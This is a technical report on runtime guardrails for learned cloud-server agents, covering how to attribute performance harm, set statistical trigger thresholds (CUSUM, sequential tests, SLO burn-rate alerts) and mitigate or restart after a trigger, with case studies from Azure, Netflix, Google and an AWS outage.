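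A simple before-and-after comparison needs no second group, but anything else that changed in the meantime can distort it. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples from Azure. In the first, faults that stopped software containers from starting appeared on more than 200 clusters around the time of an operating-system update, but defective firmware caused them, and they had begun before the update. In the second, failed requests rise on weekdays because customers create more virtual machines then, so an update released on a Sunday night can look harmful by Monday.

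The idle-processor study also relied on a before-and-after comparison. Its evidence is fairly strong because the fall was very large and occurred in three regions that started from different levels. Wang, Jia and colleagues also cite a fall in live migrations, in which the provider moves running VMs to other servers, as independent confirmation. This evidence is less independent than they suggest, because the platform starts these migrations when enough VMs exceed the same 5% steal-time limit.

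Before-and-after comparisons suit agents that make occasional, lasting changes. A core lender makes a new decision 40 times a second, so the only true baseline is the period before anyone installed it.

Keeping some servers without the agent accounts for weekday peaks and other influences that affect both groups, but those servers lose the agent's benefit. The two groups must not affect each other. If the agent slows its servers and a load balancer redirects some of their requests to the others, the others' readings also get worse, and the comparison understates the harm.

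The remaining option is to switch the agent on and off on the same server, which removes differences between machines. The timing should be random, because a fixed schedule can coincide with a cycle in the workload. One workload in SOL's tests received a batch of work every 100 seconds, so running the agent for 50 seconds and pausing it for the next 50 could compare busy periods with the agent to idle periods without it. The overclocking agent already contains a small random experiment. It picks a speed at random 10% of the time, from three speeds in the published tests, so it is randomly assigned normal speed for about two seconds in every minute. Comparing those seconds with the ones randomly assigned higher speeds shows the effect of the extra speed.

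Switching the agent on and off works only when its effects end soon after it stops. Cores return within about 10 milliseconds, so short periods are enough for an agent that lends cores. A memory agent needs longer periods because data has to move back, and the analyst should discard the beginning of each period. Wear from overclocking doesn't reverse, so switching cannot reveal it.

### How Azure SQL checks its own changes

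Microsoft's database service has applied before-and-after comparison on a very large scale. *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (Das, Grbic and colleagues, 2019) describes a service that recommended indexes for every database in Azure SQL and created them automatically for a large fraction. An index lets a database find certain rows without reading the whole table, but it slows writes because the database has to update the index whenever the data changes. The service is relevant here because it repeatedly observes a live system and changes it, although index tuners usually choose indexes by estimating the resources queries would use, not with a learned model.

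Those estimates can be wrong, so the service checked each index after creating it. According to *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), it compared the processor time of each affected query before and after the change, and dropped the index if queries had got worse. Processor time suits attribution because a query that queues behind others takes longer to finish but uses roughly the same amount of processor time. The check lasted up to three days, or until the service had analysed all the relevant queries. Brent Ozar (2019), a database consultant, notes that the full three days could be necessary when the affected queries ran rarely. The service did not check indexes that administrators created by hand from its recommendations.

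Wu, Dutt and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* that the service had to revert about 11% of the indexes it created, a figure they take from the 2019 paper. Their own experiments show why it matters to check individual queries. They created recommended indexes for 724 queries, one query at a time. Total running time fell from 5.44 hours to 2.88, so a guardrail on that total would have missed the 46 queries that became significantly slower.

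The consultancy Virtual-DBA investigated a case that shows the same thing in a live database. Azure SQL created an index and then reverted it. Resource use had risen by only 3.89% across the whole database but by 108.15% for the affected queries. The cause was a frequent bulk insert, which had to update the new index each time it loaded rows. Azure's validation report didn't identify the query, so the consultants had to find it in the database's query history. A guardrail that records which workload crossed the limit would spare its operators this search.

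Microsoft still documents automatic indexing. According to its guide to automatic tuning in Azure SQL, the service reverts a change that brings no improvement, even if the change does no harm. The most detailed recent account of Microsoft's methods covers a related feature, automatic plan correction. A query plan is the sequence of steps the database uses to answer a query. When a new plan is slower than an earlier one, the feature makes the database return to the earlier plan.

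theSQLSith (2026), in *Query plan regressions got you down?*, a post on Microsoft's SQL Server blog, explains how the test for a slower plan has changed. The original version required at least 15 executions of each plan and looked for a difference in average processor time of more than three standard deviations. Suppose a query's average rises from 100 to 200 milliseconds, and individual executions have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds under both plans. Three standard deviations are 120 milliseconds, so the old test misses a doubling.

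The current version uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here x̄ is the average for each plan, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of executions. With 15 executions of each plan, the standard error in the example is about 15 milliseconds, and the difference between the averages is almost seven times as large. Welch's test compares the change with the uncertainty in the averages, which shrinks as executions accumulate, whereas the old test compared it with the scatter of individual executions. Welch's test also allows the two plans to vary by different amounts. It can begin after three executions of the new plan and continues with more if the result is unclear.

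Both versions are biased towards fast executions because they count only queries that have finished. If a new plan is quick for some inputs and takes minutes for others, the quick executions finish first, and the feature may approve the plan before any slow one finishes. Microsoft offers an additional check five minutes after the plan change, but administrators have to enable it.

Microsoft's *Automatic tuning* describes a further safeguard. After forcing the old plan, the database monitors its performance and stops forcing it if it does no better than the new one. Reverting therefore also tests the diagnosis, because if it doesn't help, the new plan probably wasn't the problem.

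### How Gandalf assigns blame for bad updates

A database's tuning service has the exact time of each change it makes, so it can compare the same queries before and after. It is harder to tell which change caused an effect when many teams change a system at once. Li, Cheng and colleagues counted more than 300 software deployments a day in Azure, and about 45% of clusters received more than one on the same day. Gandalf, the system they built, monitors all the deployments together and stops those that appear to cause faults.

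For each type of fault, Gandalf forecasts an expected hourly number from the past 30 days and flags counts more than four standard deviations away. It then looks for a responsible update. A fault counts as a vote against every update that the same machine received shortly before it. A fault that precedes an update counts as a veto, since the update cannot have caused it. Gandalf adds up votes and vetoes across machines and calculates a score for each pair of fault and update:

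score = Σ wᵢ log[(Pᵢ − B + 1) / (B + 1)]

*Pᵢ* is the number of votes within one of four periods after the update: an hour, a day, three days, and all the time since. *B* is the number of vetoes from the three days before the update. The weights *wᵢ* are largest for the shortest period, because an update is more likely to have caused a fault that soon follows it. The sum includes only periods with more votes than vetoes. With a single period, a weight of 1 and natural logarithms, 40 faults after an update and two before it give a score of log(39/3), or about 2.6. If 40 follow and 35 precede, as might happen with faulty firmware, the score is log(6/36), or about −1.8.

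Gandalf also checks where the faults occur. It calculates the share of affected machines that received the update, and rules out the update as the cause if that share is below a set level, such as 90%. If 100 machines have the fault and only 30 of them received the update, another cause must be involved. Because Azure releases updates in stages, machines without the update serve as a control group, and no one has to set them aside. Finally, Gandalf selects the update with the highest score, reducing the scores of older updates, and uses a trained classifier to decide whether the damage is widespread enough to stop the release.

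Gandalf runs a fast analysis that covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes. A slower analysis takes about three hours but covers 30 days, so it can find delayed problems, such as one that emerged more than 32 hours after a deployment. Over eight months, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on customers' servers. Its decisions to stop an update there were correct 92.4% of the time, and no update it allowed caused a major outage.

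One faulty update deleted a folder that nothing needed at the time. When a customer's operating-system update later tried to use the folder and failed, Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the customer's update. In another case, Gandalf's warning was correct, but a team dismissed it because, in their experience, faults of that kind had nothing to do with their component. The release manager let the update continue. Gandalf flagged the update again at the next stage, and the team found that their code was at fault.

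Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* presents Gandalf as a global watchdog above the local ones on individual components. Uber also needs evidence from many places. Its engineers found that 1.4% of 500,000 changes to their shared code affected more than 100 services each. Many services automatically return to a safe version when a deployment goes wrong, but not every affected service will detect the problem.

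Gandalf's method would need some adaptation for a learned agent, because it relies on knowing when each change took place and a model that learns continuously on the server has no release date. A provider could instead use the times of the agent's actions, recording when a core lender takes cores and counting the long waits shortly before and after. If most of the waits begin before the agent acts, the agent is probably responding to a busy period that would have caused them anyway. Installing the agent on some servers before others would provide the comparison group, as staggered releases do for software updates.

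### When to stop the agent without knowing the cause

All these methods take time, and customers may be suffering in the meantime. Whether to wait depends on what a mistaken stop costs. Let *p* be the probability that the agent is responsible, *h* the net harm it does per second if it is, and *T* the time needed to find out. Let *b* be the benefit per second of a harmless agent and *D* the time it stays stopped. Stopping at once is better when

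*p* × *h* × *T* > (1 − *p*) × *b* × *D*

For SmartHarvest, *D* is 10 seconds. If attribution took five minutes, as Gandalf's fast analysis does, *T* would be 300 seconds. Even if a second of harm mattered no more than a second of benefit, stopping would be right whenever the agent was more than about 3% likely to be responsible. A mistaken stop loses 20 core-seconds of batch work if the agent was lending two cores. At the search service's test load of 500 queries a second, waiting five minutes exposes 150,000 queries to possible delay.

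The calculation is less favourable when something other than the agent keeps the readings bad. The guardrail stops the agent again after each 10-second pause, and the total time stopped may be as long as the investigation would have been. If *D* equals *T*, and harm and benefit are still weighted equally, stopping the agent is worthwhile only if it is more likely than not to be responsible. But a provider will usually care much more about slowing customers' workloads than about slowing batch jobs. If it gives harm to customers ten times the weight, the required probability drops from 50% to about 9%. Returning cores may also help customers during a surge in demand that the agent did not cause.

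Other changes are hard to undo. Dropping a useful index slows every query that relied on it, and rebuilding it takes work, so Azure SQL can reasonably take days to gather evidence. Stopping a security update by mistake can be worse. In early 2018, Azure updated the operating systems on millions of machines to protect customers from Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws. A false alarm that halted that release would have left customers exposed.

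Mistaken stops also add up. A core lender that stops for 10 seconds once a minute loses a sixth of its lending time, and nobody may notice if each stop seems harmless. A provider that skips attribution when the guardrail triggers can still work out the cause later from the records. One way is to run the guardrail's measurement on servers without the agent and count how often the guardrail would have triggered there. If it would have triggered nearly as often as on servers with the agent, most of the stops are probably mistaken.

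## Setting the threshold, the window and the check interval

A provider that has chosen an impact metric still has to decide how bad the readings must be, and for how long, before the guardrail stops the agent. A rule that triggers too easily loses the benefit of a harmless agent, while one that triggers too slowly prolongs the harm to customers. The standard measures of these two errors are the average time between false alarms and the average delay between a real change and the alarm (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012, *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*).

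Both errors have a price. Let false triggers come every *A* seconds on average, each wasting a benefit *C*. Let real harm begin every *H* seconds and cost *h* per second until the guardrail triggers, *d* seconds later. The average cost per second is then

C/A + (h × d)/H

A higher limit or a longer window usually increases both *A* and *d*, so it makes false triggers cheaper and late triggers more expensive.

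### Counting slow samples

P99 is above a limit when more than 1% of samples are, so a guardrail on P99 only has to count slow samples (those over the limit). If each sample independently has the same probability *q* of being slow, the count in a window of *n* samples follows a binomial distribution with mean *nq* and standard deviation √(*nq*(1 − *q*)).

Suppose 0.5% of samples are slow on a healthy server, and the guardrail counts a window as bad when 1% or more are slow. A window of 10,000 samples contains 50 slow ones on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. A bad window has at least 100 slow samples, seven standard deviations above the average, and this happens by chance in about 3 windows out of 10 billion.

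A window of 200 samples contains one slow sample on average, and two are enough to make it bad. The chance of no slow samples is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 36.7%, and the chance of exactly one is 36.9%. The remaining 26.4% of windows are bad even though nothing is wrong. Requiring two bad windows in a row, as the core lender does, cuts this to about 7% of pairs, which is still far too many. With 500-millisecond windows, the guardrail would trigger after about nine seconds of lending on average. If each trigger were followed by a 10-second pause, a harmless agent would spend more than half its time stopped.

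| Samples per 500 ms window | Average number slow | Number that makes the window bad | Windows bad by chance | Average time to a false trigger (two bad in a row) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2 | 26% | 9 s |
| 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 3% | 9 min |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.3% | 12 h |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 | 3 in 10 billion | Effectively never |

A server with 1,000 samples per window could double the window to one second. False triggers would then occur about once a day instead of every nine minutes, but the guardrail would detect severe harm 0.75 seconds later on average. If the agent lends two cores and each false trigger stops it for 10 seconds, the change saves roughly 3,200 core-seconds of batch work a day. When real harm occurs once a day, the longer window is worthwhile unless the provider considers a second of harm worse than losing about 4,300 core-seconds of batch work. When real harm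 occurs every minute, that figure drops to about three core-seconds, and most providers would keep the shorter window.

### Clumps of slow samples and quiet machines

In practice, slow waits on one server tend to occur together. If they come in clumps of ten, a window of 10,000 samples contains five clumps on average and is bad if it contains at least ten. About 3% of windows do, the same as with 1,000 independent samples. Requiring two bad windows in a row also helps less than multiplying their probabilities suggests, because a busy spell that crosses the boundary between two windows can make both bad.

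An engineer can check for clumping by comparing the variance of the counts in healthy windows with the binomial variance, *nq*(1 − *q*). If the observed variance is ten times as large, the effective sample size is about a tenth of the nominal one. A more direct method is to replay the rule over recordings from servers without the agent.

Quiet machines have too few samples even without clumping. When a window holds 100 samples or fewer, a single slow one makes the window bad. The simplest remedy is for the guardrail to extend the window until it has a minimum number of samples, say 2,000. At 400 samples a second this takes five seconds, which slows detection. A starved virtual processor may never record enough waits to reach the minimum, so the guardrail also needs a limit on the longest wait, including waits that haven't finished.

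Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter on when to notify engineers of a failing service, discusses the same problem for services with little traffic. If a service receives 10 requests an hour and its target is 99.9% success over 30 days, the target allows only seven failures in that time, and one failure makes the hourly error rate 10%. Google suggests generating artificial requests, monitoring several related services together, or making clients retry so that one failure matters less. All three have drawbacks. For example, artificial requests may keep succeeding while real ones fail, and a group of services can look healthy when one member has failed completely. For a core lender, the equivalent of artificial traffic would be a small task that wakes at regular intervals and records how long it waits for a core.

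### How often to check

The check interval is a separate choice from the window. In the guardrail language that Saxena and colleagues propose, a developer specifies a rule separately from when the system evaluates it, which can be at regular intervals or whenever a particular function runs. Their example for a storage predictor checks once a second that at most 5% of requests go to a slow disk by mistake. A longer interval uses less processor time but delays detection, because checking at regular intervals adds half an interval to the detection delay on average.

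Back-to-back windows add a further delay because the guardrail has to wait for the current window to close. A sliding window avoids this. If the guardrail checks the latest 500 milliseconds every 50 milliseconds and acts on one bad window, it detects a jump from 0.5% to 20% slow samples within about 65 milliseconds. However, it runs ten times as many checks as it would with back-to-back windows, each with some chance of a false trigger. False triggers increase less than tenfold because overlapping windows share most of their samples.

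Any rule that requires several bad windows in a row, like the core lender's, can miss intermittent harm. Google gives the example of a service that fails completely for five minutes in every ten. An alert that requires ten minutes of continuous failure never fires, even though each episode uses up almost 12% of the failures allowed for the month. Google advises against such duration rules, except occasionally to filter out very brief noise. The core lender uses its two windows for that purpose. A guardrail that triggered on two bad windows out of any three consecutive ones would also catch harm that fills every other window, but it would produce roughly twice as many false triggers.

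### Adding up the evidence

A window rule discards each window's count once the window has passed. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, instead keeps a running total that rises with each slow sample and falls with each fast one. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes the version for yes-or-no outcomes, which hospitals use to check whether more patients are dying than expected:

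Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + Wₙ)

Here *Sₙ* is the total after *n* samples and *Wₙ* is the contribution of the latest one. To use the test in a guardrail, an engineer follows four steps:

1. Choose the normal rate of slow samples, *p₀*, and a harmful rate worth detecting quickly, *p₁*.
2. Add ln(*p₁*/*p₀*) to the total for each slow sample, and ln((1 − *p₁*)/(1 − *p₀*)), a small negative number, for each fast one.
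3. Reset the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so that a long healthy period does not build up credit against later harm.
4. Trigger when the total exceeds a limit, *h*.

With a normal rate of 0.5% and a harmful rate of 2%, each slow sample adds 1.39 to the total and each fast one subtracts 0.015. About 91 fast samples cancel one slow one, so the total tends to rise when more than about 1.1% of samples are slow. For independent samples, the average number of samples between false triggers is at least eʰ, where h is the limit. At 4,000 samples a second, a limit of 19 gives about 180 million samples, or 12 hours, which matches the window rule. If all samples become slow, the test triggers after 14 samples, or about 4 milliseconds. If 2% become slow, the test takes about 0.4 seconds to trigger.

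Accumulating evidence across readings helps most with small, persistent changes. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) compares a cumulative sum with a chart that tests each reading separately, using records of escalator faults and repairs. By the 16th observation, the cumulative sum had risen far enough to signal a change even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The other chart missed the change even at a looser setting that allows one false alarm in 50.

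The test depends heavily on its assumptions. If the server's normal rate of slow waits is 1.2% instead of 0.5%, the total climbs and the guardrail triggers after about three seconds even though nothing has changed. Clumps of slow waits can also cause false triggers. A clump of ten adds almost 14 to the total, so two clumps within about 0.14 seconds of each other are enough. If 0.5% of waits are slow and all come in such clumps, this happens every few seconds. An engineer could count each clump as a single event, or set the limit by replaying healthy recordings instead of using the formula.

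Ross and colleagues designed a test for cases where the normal rate of slow samples is unknown. After each sample, it splits the data into "before" and "after" at every possible point and checks whether slow samples are unusually common afterwards. Its thresholds are conservative when slow samples are rare. When 1% of samples were slow, a test set for one false alarm in 500 samples produced about one in 1,000.

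A test that only counts slow samples ignores how slow they were, so a wait just over the limit counts the same as one a thousand times longer. The software paper warns that reducing survival times to a yes-or-no outcome can delay detection in the same way, and recommends using the times themselves where available.

### Tests that stay valid under continual checking

If the provider keeps some servers without the agent, the guardrail can compare the two groups directly, without a fixed normal rate. An ordinary statistical test is unsuitable for this because its false-alarm rate applies to a single use, and repeating the test as data arrives makes a false alarm more likely.

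At Netflix, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) measured how repeated testing affects false alarms in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical groups and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. Their own sequential test raised none.

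Their test estimates the full distribution of a metric in each group and draws a band around each estimate. With a stated probability, the band contains the true distribution at every moment, whereas an ordinary band offers that probability only at a single moment. Engineers can therefore check continually and stop as soon as the two bands separate. With 10,000 samples and a 5% error rate, their band is about twice as wide as an ordinary one. Because the test compares whole distributions, it can also detect when one group has more very slow responses but the same average.

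Netflix used the test on new versions of its app, which it first gave to a random group of users. The test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were taking longer to start, and 11 seconds to detect a bug that prevented playback. The company's previous method would have taken 30 minutes or more.

Unlike a new release, a running agent may start doing harm long after the comparison begins, when hours of healthy samples dilute the bad ones. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes change detection as an extension of sequential testing to data that begin healthy and may change at an unknown time. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) provides methods for this that resemble cumulative sums and guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms, without assuming a particular distribution. Its main example, detecting a change in the average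 of a bounded measurement, doesn't require independent, identically distributed samples either. This suits a guardrail that records each sample as 0 or 1, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of slow samples that arrive in clumps. Such guarantees generally require the chance of a slow sample, given everything before it, to stay below a set level while the system is healthy, and in the middle of a clump the chance is higher than that.

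The two kinds of test also give different guarantees. Netflix's limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which suits a release that engineers test once. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this stricter guarantee often means a longer delay than controlling the average time between false alarms. Controlling the average time is usually the better choice for a guardrail that runs for years and restarts its agent after each trigger, because an occasional false alarm is acceptable there.

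### Alerts on how fast an error budget is being spent

An SLO that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days allows an error budget of 0.1% of requests. The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the error rate that would use up the budget in exactly 30 days. At a burn rate of 10, the budget lasts three days instead of 30.

Google develops its recommended rule by showing where simpler ones fail. An alert that fires whenever errors exceed 0.1% over 10 minutes detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but it could fire 144 times a day while the service still met its SLO. Measuring over 36 hours removes most of these alerts, but the alert then keeps firing for up to 36 hours after an outage. An alert that fires at a burn rate of 36 over one hour misses a steady burn rate of 35, which uses up the month's error budget in 20.5 hours.

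The recommended rule uses several burn-rate thresholds, each checked over a long and a short window. The alert fires only when the burn rate exceeds the same threshold over both windows.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget spent over the long window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Call an engineer now |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Call an engineer now |
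| 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 10% | File a ticket |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | File a ticket |

The long window shows the damage is significant, and the short one shows it is still going on. For example, 2% of a 30-day budget is 14.4 hours' worth, so spending it in one hour is a burn rate of 14.4. With a 99.9% target, a total outage reaches this burn rate in 52 seconds, and a 2% error rate reaches it in 43 minutes. The alert stops about five minutes after the errors do, rather than an hour after.

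These numbers don't suit every target. Google points out that a service with a 90% target can never exceed a burn rate of 10, so the 14.4 rule would never fire. SOL's memory agent has to keep 80% of accesses local, which leaves a budget of 20% and a maximum burn rate of 5. Even if every access went to slow memory, neither of the urgent rules would fire.

### Comparing the delays

The table below applies each method to a server that records 4,000 waits a second, of which 0.5% are normally slow. The figures assume independent samples, and the budget rules use a target of 99% fast waits. The comparison test assumes that the control group is the same size and that the harm begins when the test does.

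| Method | 2% of waits slow | 20% slow | All slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad 500 ms windows in a row | 0.7–1.2 s | 0.5–1.0 s | 0.5–1.0 s |
| Cumulative sum, limit 19 | 0.4 s | 0.02 s | 0.004 s |
| Netflix's comparison test, 5% error rate | 37 s | 0.2 s | 0.008 s |
| Google's budget rules | 24 h | 43 min | 8 min |

The cumulative sum is fastest in every case because it assumes the most: a known normal rate, a chosen harmful rate and independent samples. The comparison test is slow to detect small harm because its band is equally wide across the distribution, while the change affects only 1.5% of waits. The window rule takes about as long to detect a disaster as a moderate problem, but it is simple and less sensitive to an error in the assumed normal rate.

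Google chose its windows for human engineers, and they are far too long for a core lender. A provider could shorten them all 720-fold, so that the budget covers an hour instead of 30 days. The 1-hour and 5-minute windows would become 5 seconds and 0.4 seconds, and the delays in the table would fall to two minutes, 3.6 seconds and 0.7 seconds. The original 30-day budget alert is still useful alongside a fast guardrail because it would detect harm that builds up over repeated incidents. If an agent does a second of harm, stops, restarts and does it again, the fast guardrail may handle each incident correctly while the total harm keeps growing.

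### Choosing the limit

If the service has an SLO, the limit can come from it. Suppose the SLO requires 99.9% of requests to finish within 100 milliseconds over 30 days, and the service uses four fifths of its error budget without the agent. At a steady load, the remaining 0.02% of requests is equivalent to 518 seconds in which every request is slow. If each incident makes all requests slow for one second before the guardrail restores the cores, the remaining budget allows about 17 incidents a day. An agent that caused an incident immediately after every 10-second pause would use up the rest of the month's budget in about an hour and a half.

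The limit should usually be stricter than the target, because some harm occurs before the guardrail acts. The memory agent's limit is the same as its target, 20% slow accesses, so its guardrail acts only when the agent has already missed the target for that period. A limit of 15% would leave a margin but also stop the agent in some periods when it was meeting the target.

Providers that can't see their customers' response times can start from recordings made without the agent, as Wang, Arya and colleagues did for the core lender. They need many hours of recordings that include busy periods and each type of server. A proposed rule that never triggers in 300 hours of healthy recordings could still have a true rate as high as one false trigger per 100 hours, at 95% confidence. Pooling recordings from a thousand servers provides 24,000 hours in a day, although a problem common to all of them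 would affect the whole sample.

These readings show what is normal, but they don't show what level would be harmful. If waits are normally below 6 µs, a rise to 10 µs is easy to detect, but few customers would notice it.

Saxena and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and letting the system tighten them automatically as it observes normal behaviour, but they don't specify a procedure. The system could set its baseline while the agent is already doing harm. It could also later relax the limit to fit an agent that is slowly getting worse. A provider could avoid the second problem by letting software tighten limits but requiring a person to loosen them. Customers are less protected while the limits are loose, so the agent should start on servers where a mistake matters little.

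Setting separate limits for every workload would become unmanageable. Google recommends sorting requests into a few classes and using the same alert settings for every request in a class. Its example has five classes, ranging from logins, which must succeed 99.99% of the time, to background work with no target. A cloud provider could let customers choose from similar classes, so that tolerant workloads aren't held to a limit designed for the most sensitive ones.

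### How much harm is acceptable

Data cannot determine how much harm is acceptable. The core lender's 10% allowance for slower responses was an assumption. Netflix's test also requires developers to specify the largest difference they consider unimportant before it can show that a release is good enough.

An engineer could use data to show how many more core-hours a month a 10% allowance would yield than a 5% allowance, and how many additional slow requests each would cause. Choosing between them means weighing the provider's savings against its customers' delays, so someone responsible for both has to decide, and ideally the customers should know the decision.

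## What happens after a trigger: mitigation and restart

When the impact metric crosses its limit, the guardrail has to reduce the harm, and software or an engineer later has to decide whether the agent may run again. Published designs cover mitigation in much more detail than restart, although a poorly chosen restart rule can bring back most of the harm that the guardrail prevented.

### The range of mitigations

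Saxena and colleagues list four actions that a guardrail in an operating system can take: report the problem, replace the learned policy, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other work. SOL's demonstration agents use two more, returning to a fixed setting and making a partial repair.

| Mitigation | Case | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to a fixed safe setting | The overclocking agent's guardrail returns every core to normal speed | Loses the agent's benefit |
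| Hand over to an older heuristic | An operating system switches off its learned predictor of slow disks and handles requests as it did before | Brings back the heuristic's weaknesses |
| Undo part of the damage | The memory agent's guardrail moves the 100 most heavily used blocks back to fast memory | Leaves the rest of the damage in place |
| Lower the priority of other work, or stop it | Linux kills a program when memory runs out | Harms whoever owns that work |
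| Retrain the model | A model learns from newer data after its inputs change | Takes time, during which the harm continues |
| Report only | The system logs the inputs that broke a rule | Leaves the harm to continue |

An older heuristic can often take over immediately, because most operating-system policies need little history to make a decision. For example, the core lender could keep a fixed reserve of idle cores and lend the rest, instead of lending nothing. But its guardrail triggers for customers whose demand is unusually hard to predict, so the provider would not know how large a reserve they need.

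Partial repair works when a small part of the system causes most of the harm. The memory agent manages blocks of 2 megabytes, so its guardrail moves back at most 200 megabytes at a time. Wang, Berger and colleagues tested it on a program that alternated between working for 150 seconds and sleeping for 80. The repair twice brought slow accesses back below the 20% limit immediately. Later in the run, the model was wrong for several learning periods in a row, and the guardrail on its own needed several minutes to reduce slow accesses.

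Saxena and colleagues consider stopping other work a drastic step, and recommend it only when the system cannot fall back to an existing policy. Retraining and reporting don't help customers who are already affected, so a guardrail against serious harm has to combine them with another mitigation. Reporting alone suits early warnings, such as a gradual change in the model's inputs. Retraining also needs protection from abuse, because a malicious program could trigger it repeatedly.

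### What a mitigation has to achieve

A mitigation should be quick, safe to repeat, possible when the agent has crashed, and certain to leave the system in a tolerable state.

How quickly a mitigation works depends partly on whether it needs a resource that may be scarce when the guardrail triggers. The memory agent's guardrail needs free space in fast memory, and if there isn't enough, it moves as many blocks as will fit, starting with the most heavily used. In the tests, the agent reduced the use of fast memory by 51 to 64%. A provider would have to keep some of that freed memory in reserve, because if it sold all of it to other customers, the guardrail would have nowhere to move the blocks.

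A mitigation should be safe to repeat because a missing reply can mean either that the command failed or that only the reply was lost. Repeating a command to set every core to 1.5 gigahertz has no further effect, while repeating one to lower the speed by 0.4 gigahertz slows the cores again. Repeating a command to move the 100 most heavily used blocks moves the next 100, but this only uses up more fast memory.

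If the agent has crashed, its record of what it changed may be lost. SOL's CleanUp function therefore keeps no state. The core lender's version kills the agent before returning the cores, because an agent that had only hung could resume and lend them out again.

Whether the final state is tolerable depends on what customers expect. Normal processor speed is a safe setting if overclocking is an unadvertised bonus. If customers pay for the extra speed, returning to normal breaks a promise, so the guardrail needs a stricter condition for ending the overclocking.

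### Handing over while recovery is still possible

Control engineers have long used a similar arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, for aircraft and other physical systems. A decision module chooses between a complex controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple, trusted one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

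The decision module rejects any command that might lead to instability before the system carries it out. To do this, it needs the set of recoverable states, from which the backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains that this set accounts for the system's inertia, so the backup has enough time to act.

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a small rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. The designers add a safety distance of 0.2 metres and another 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors. The backup can therefore prevent a collision at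 top speed if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away. The decision module simulates each proposed action for a tenth of a second and switches to the backup if the action would leave too little room.

An impact guardrail hands over later, after its metric has crossed the limit and some harm has occurred. A provider might accept this harm, as the core lender shows. Returning cores takes up to 10 milliseconds, and a customer could need all ten of its cores sooner than that. To guarantee that nobody waits, the agent would have to lend nothing. With a guardrail on waiting times, customers put up with short delays so that the provider can use the idle cores.

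Waiting for measured harm before stopping the agent is acceptable only if the harm is small and ends when the agent stops. Phan and colleagues also studied an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. The controller cannot remove excess insulin, and its most extreme safety measure is to switch off the pump. A guardrail that waited for dangerously low blood sugar would trigger too late for this to prevent the harm.

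Simplex is harder to apply to a cloud server because it requires a reliable account of how the system will respond to an action. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to deep-learning systems, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds that such a rule is still limited mainly by how well its designers can describe the states from which the system can recover. Nobody has such a description for a server running unknown customer programs.

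### When many machines respond at once

A mitigation that is harmless on one machine can cause an outage when many machines apply it together. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes such an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in October 2025. No learned agent caused it, but the automatic response followed the same pattern as a guardrail: it took a measurement, compared it with a limit and acted on the result.

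The outage began when faulty automation deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS systems depend on. The failure spread to the systems that start virtual machines and connect them to the network. By early morning, new machines were going into service before their network settings had reached them.

AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among machines, use health checks to find and remove machines that aren't working. The checks now alternately failed and passed on healthy machines, so the system kept removing them and putting them back. This extra work overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered automatic failover, a stronger response that redirected traffic away from whole groups of data centres. Applications returned connection errors when their remaining machines could not handle the load.

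AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers switched off automatic failover, a mitigation that was by then causing the harm. Doing so brought the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. The engineers switched failover on again at 2:09 p.m., after the virtual-machine service had recovered.

Other automatic repairs failed because they needed new machines, which AWS could not reliably start. From 7:04, failed health checks led to the termination of machines that supported Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, which left Lambda short of capacity. Redshift, a data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. It started replacing them but could not finish, and the affected databases stayed unavailable, some until early the next day.

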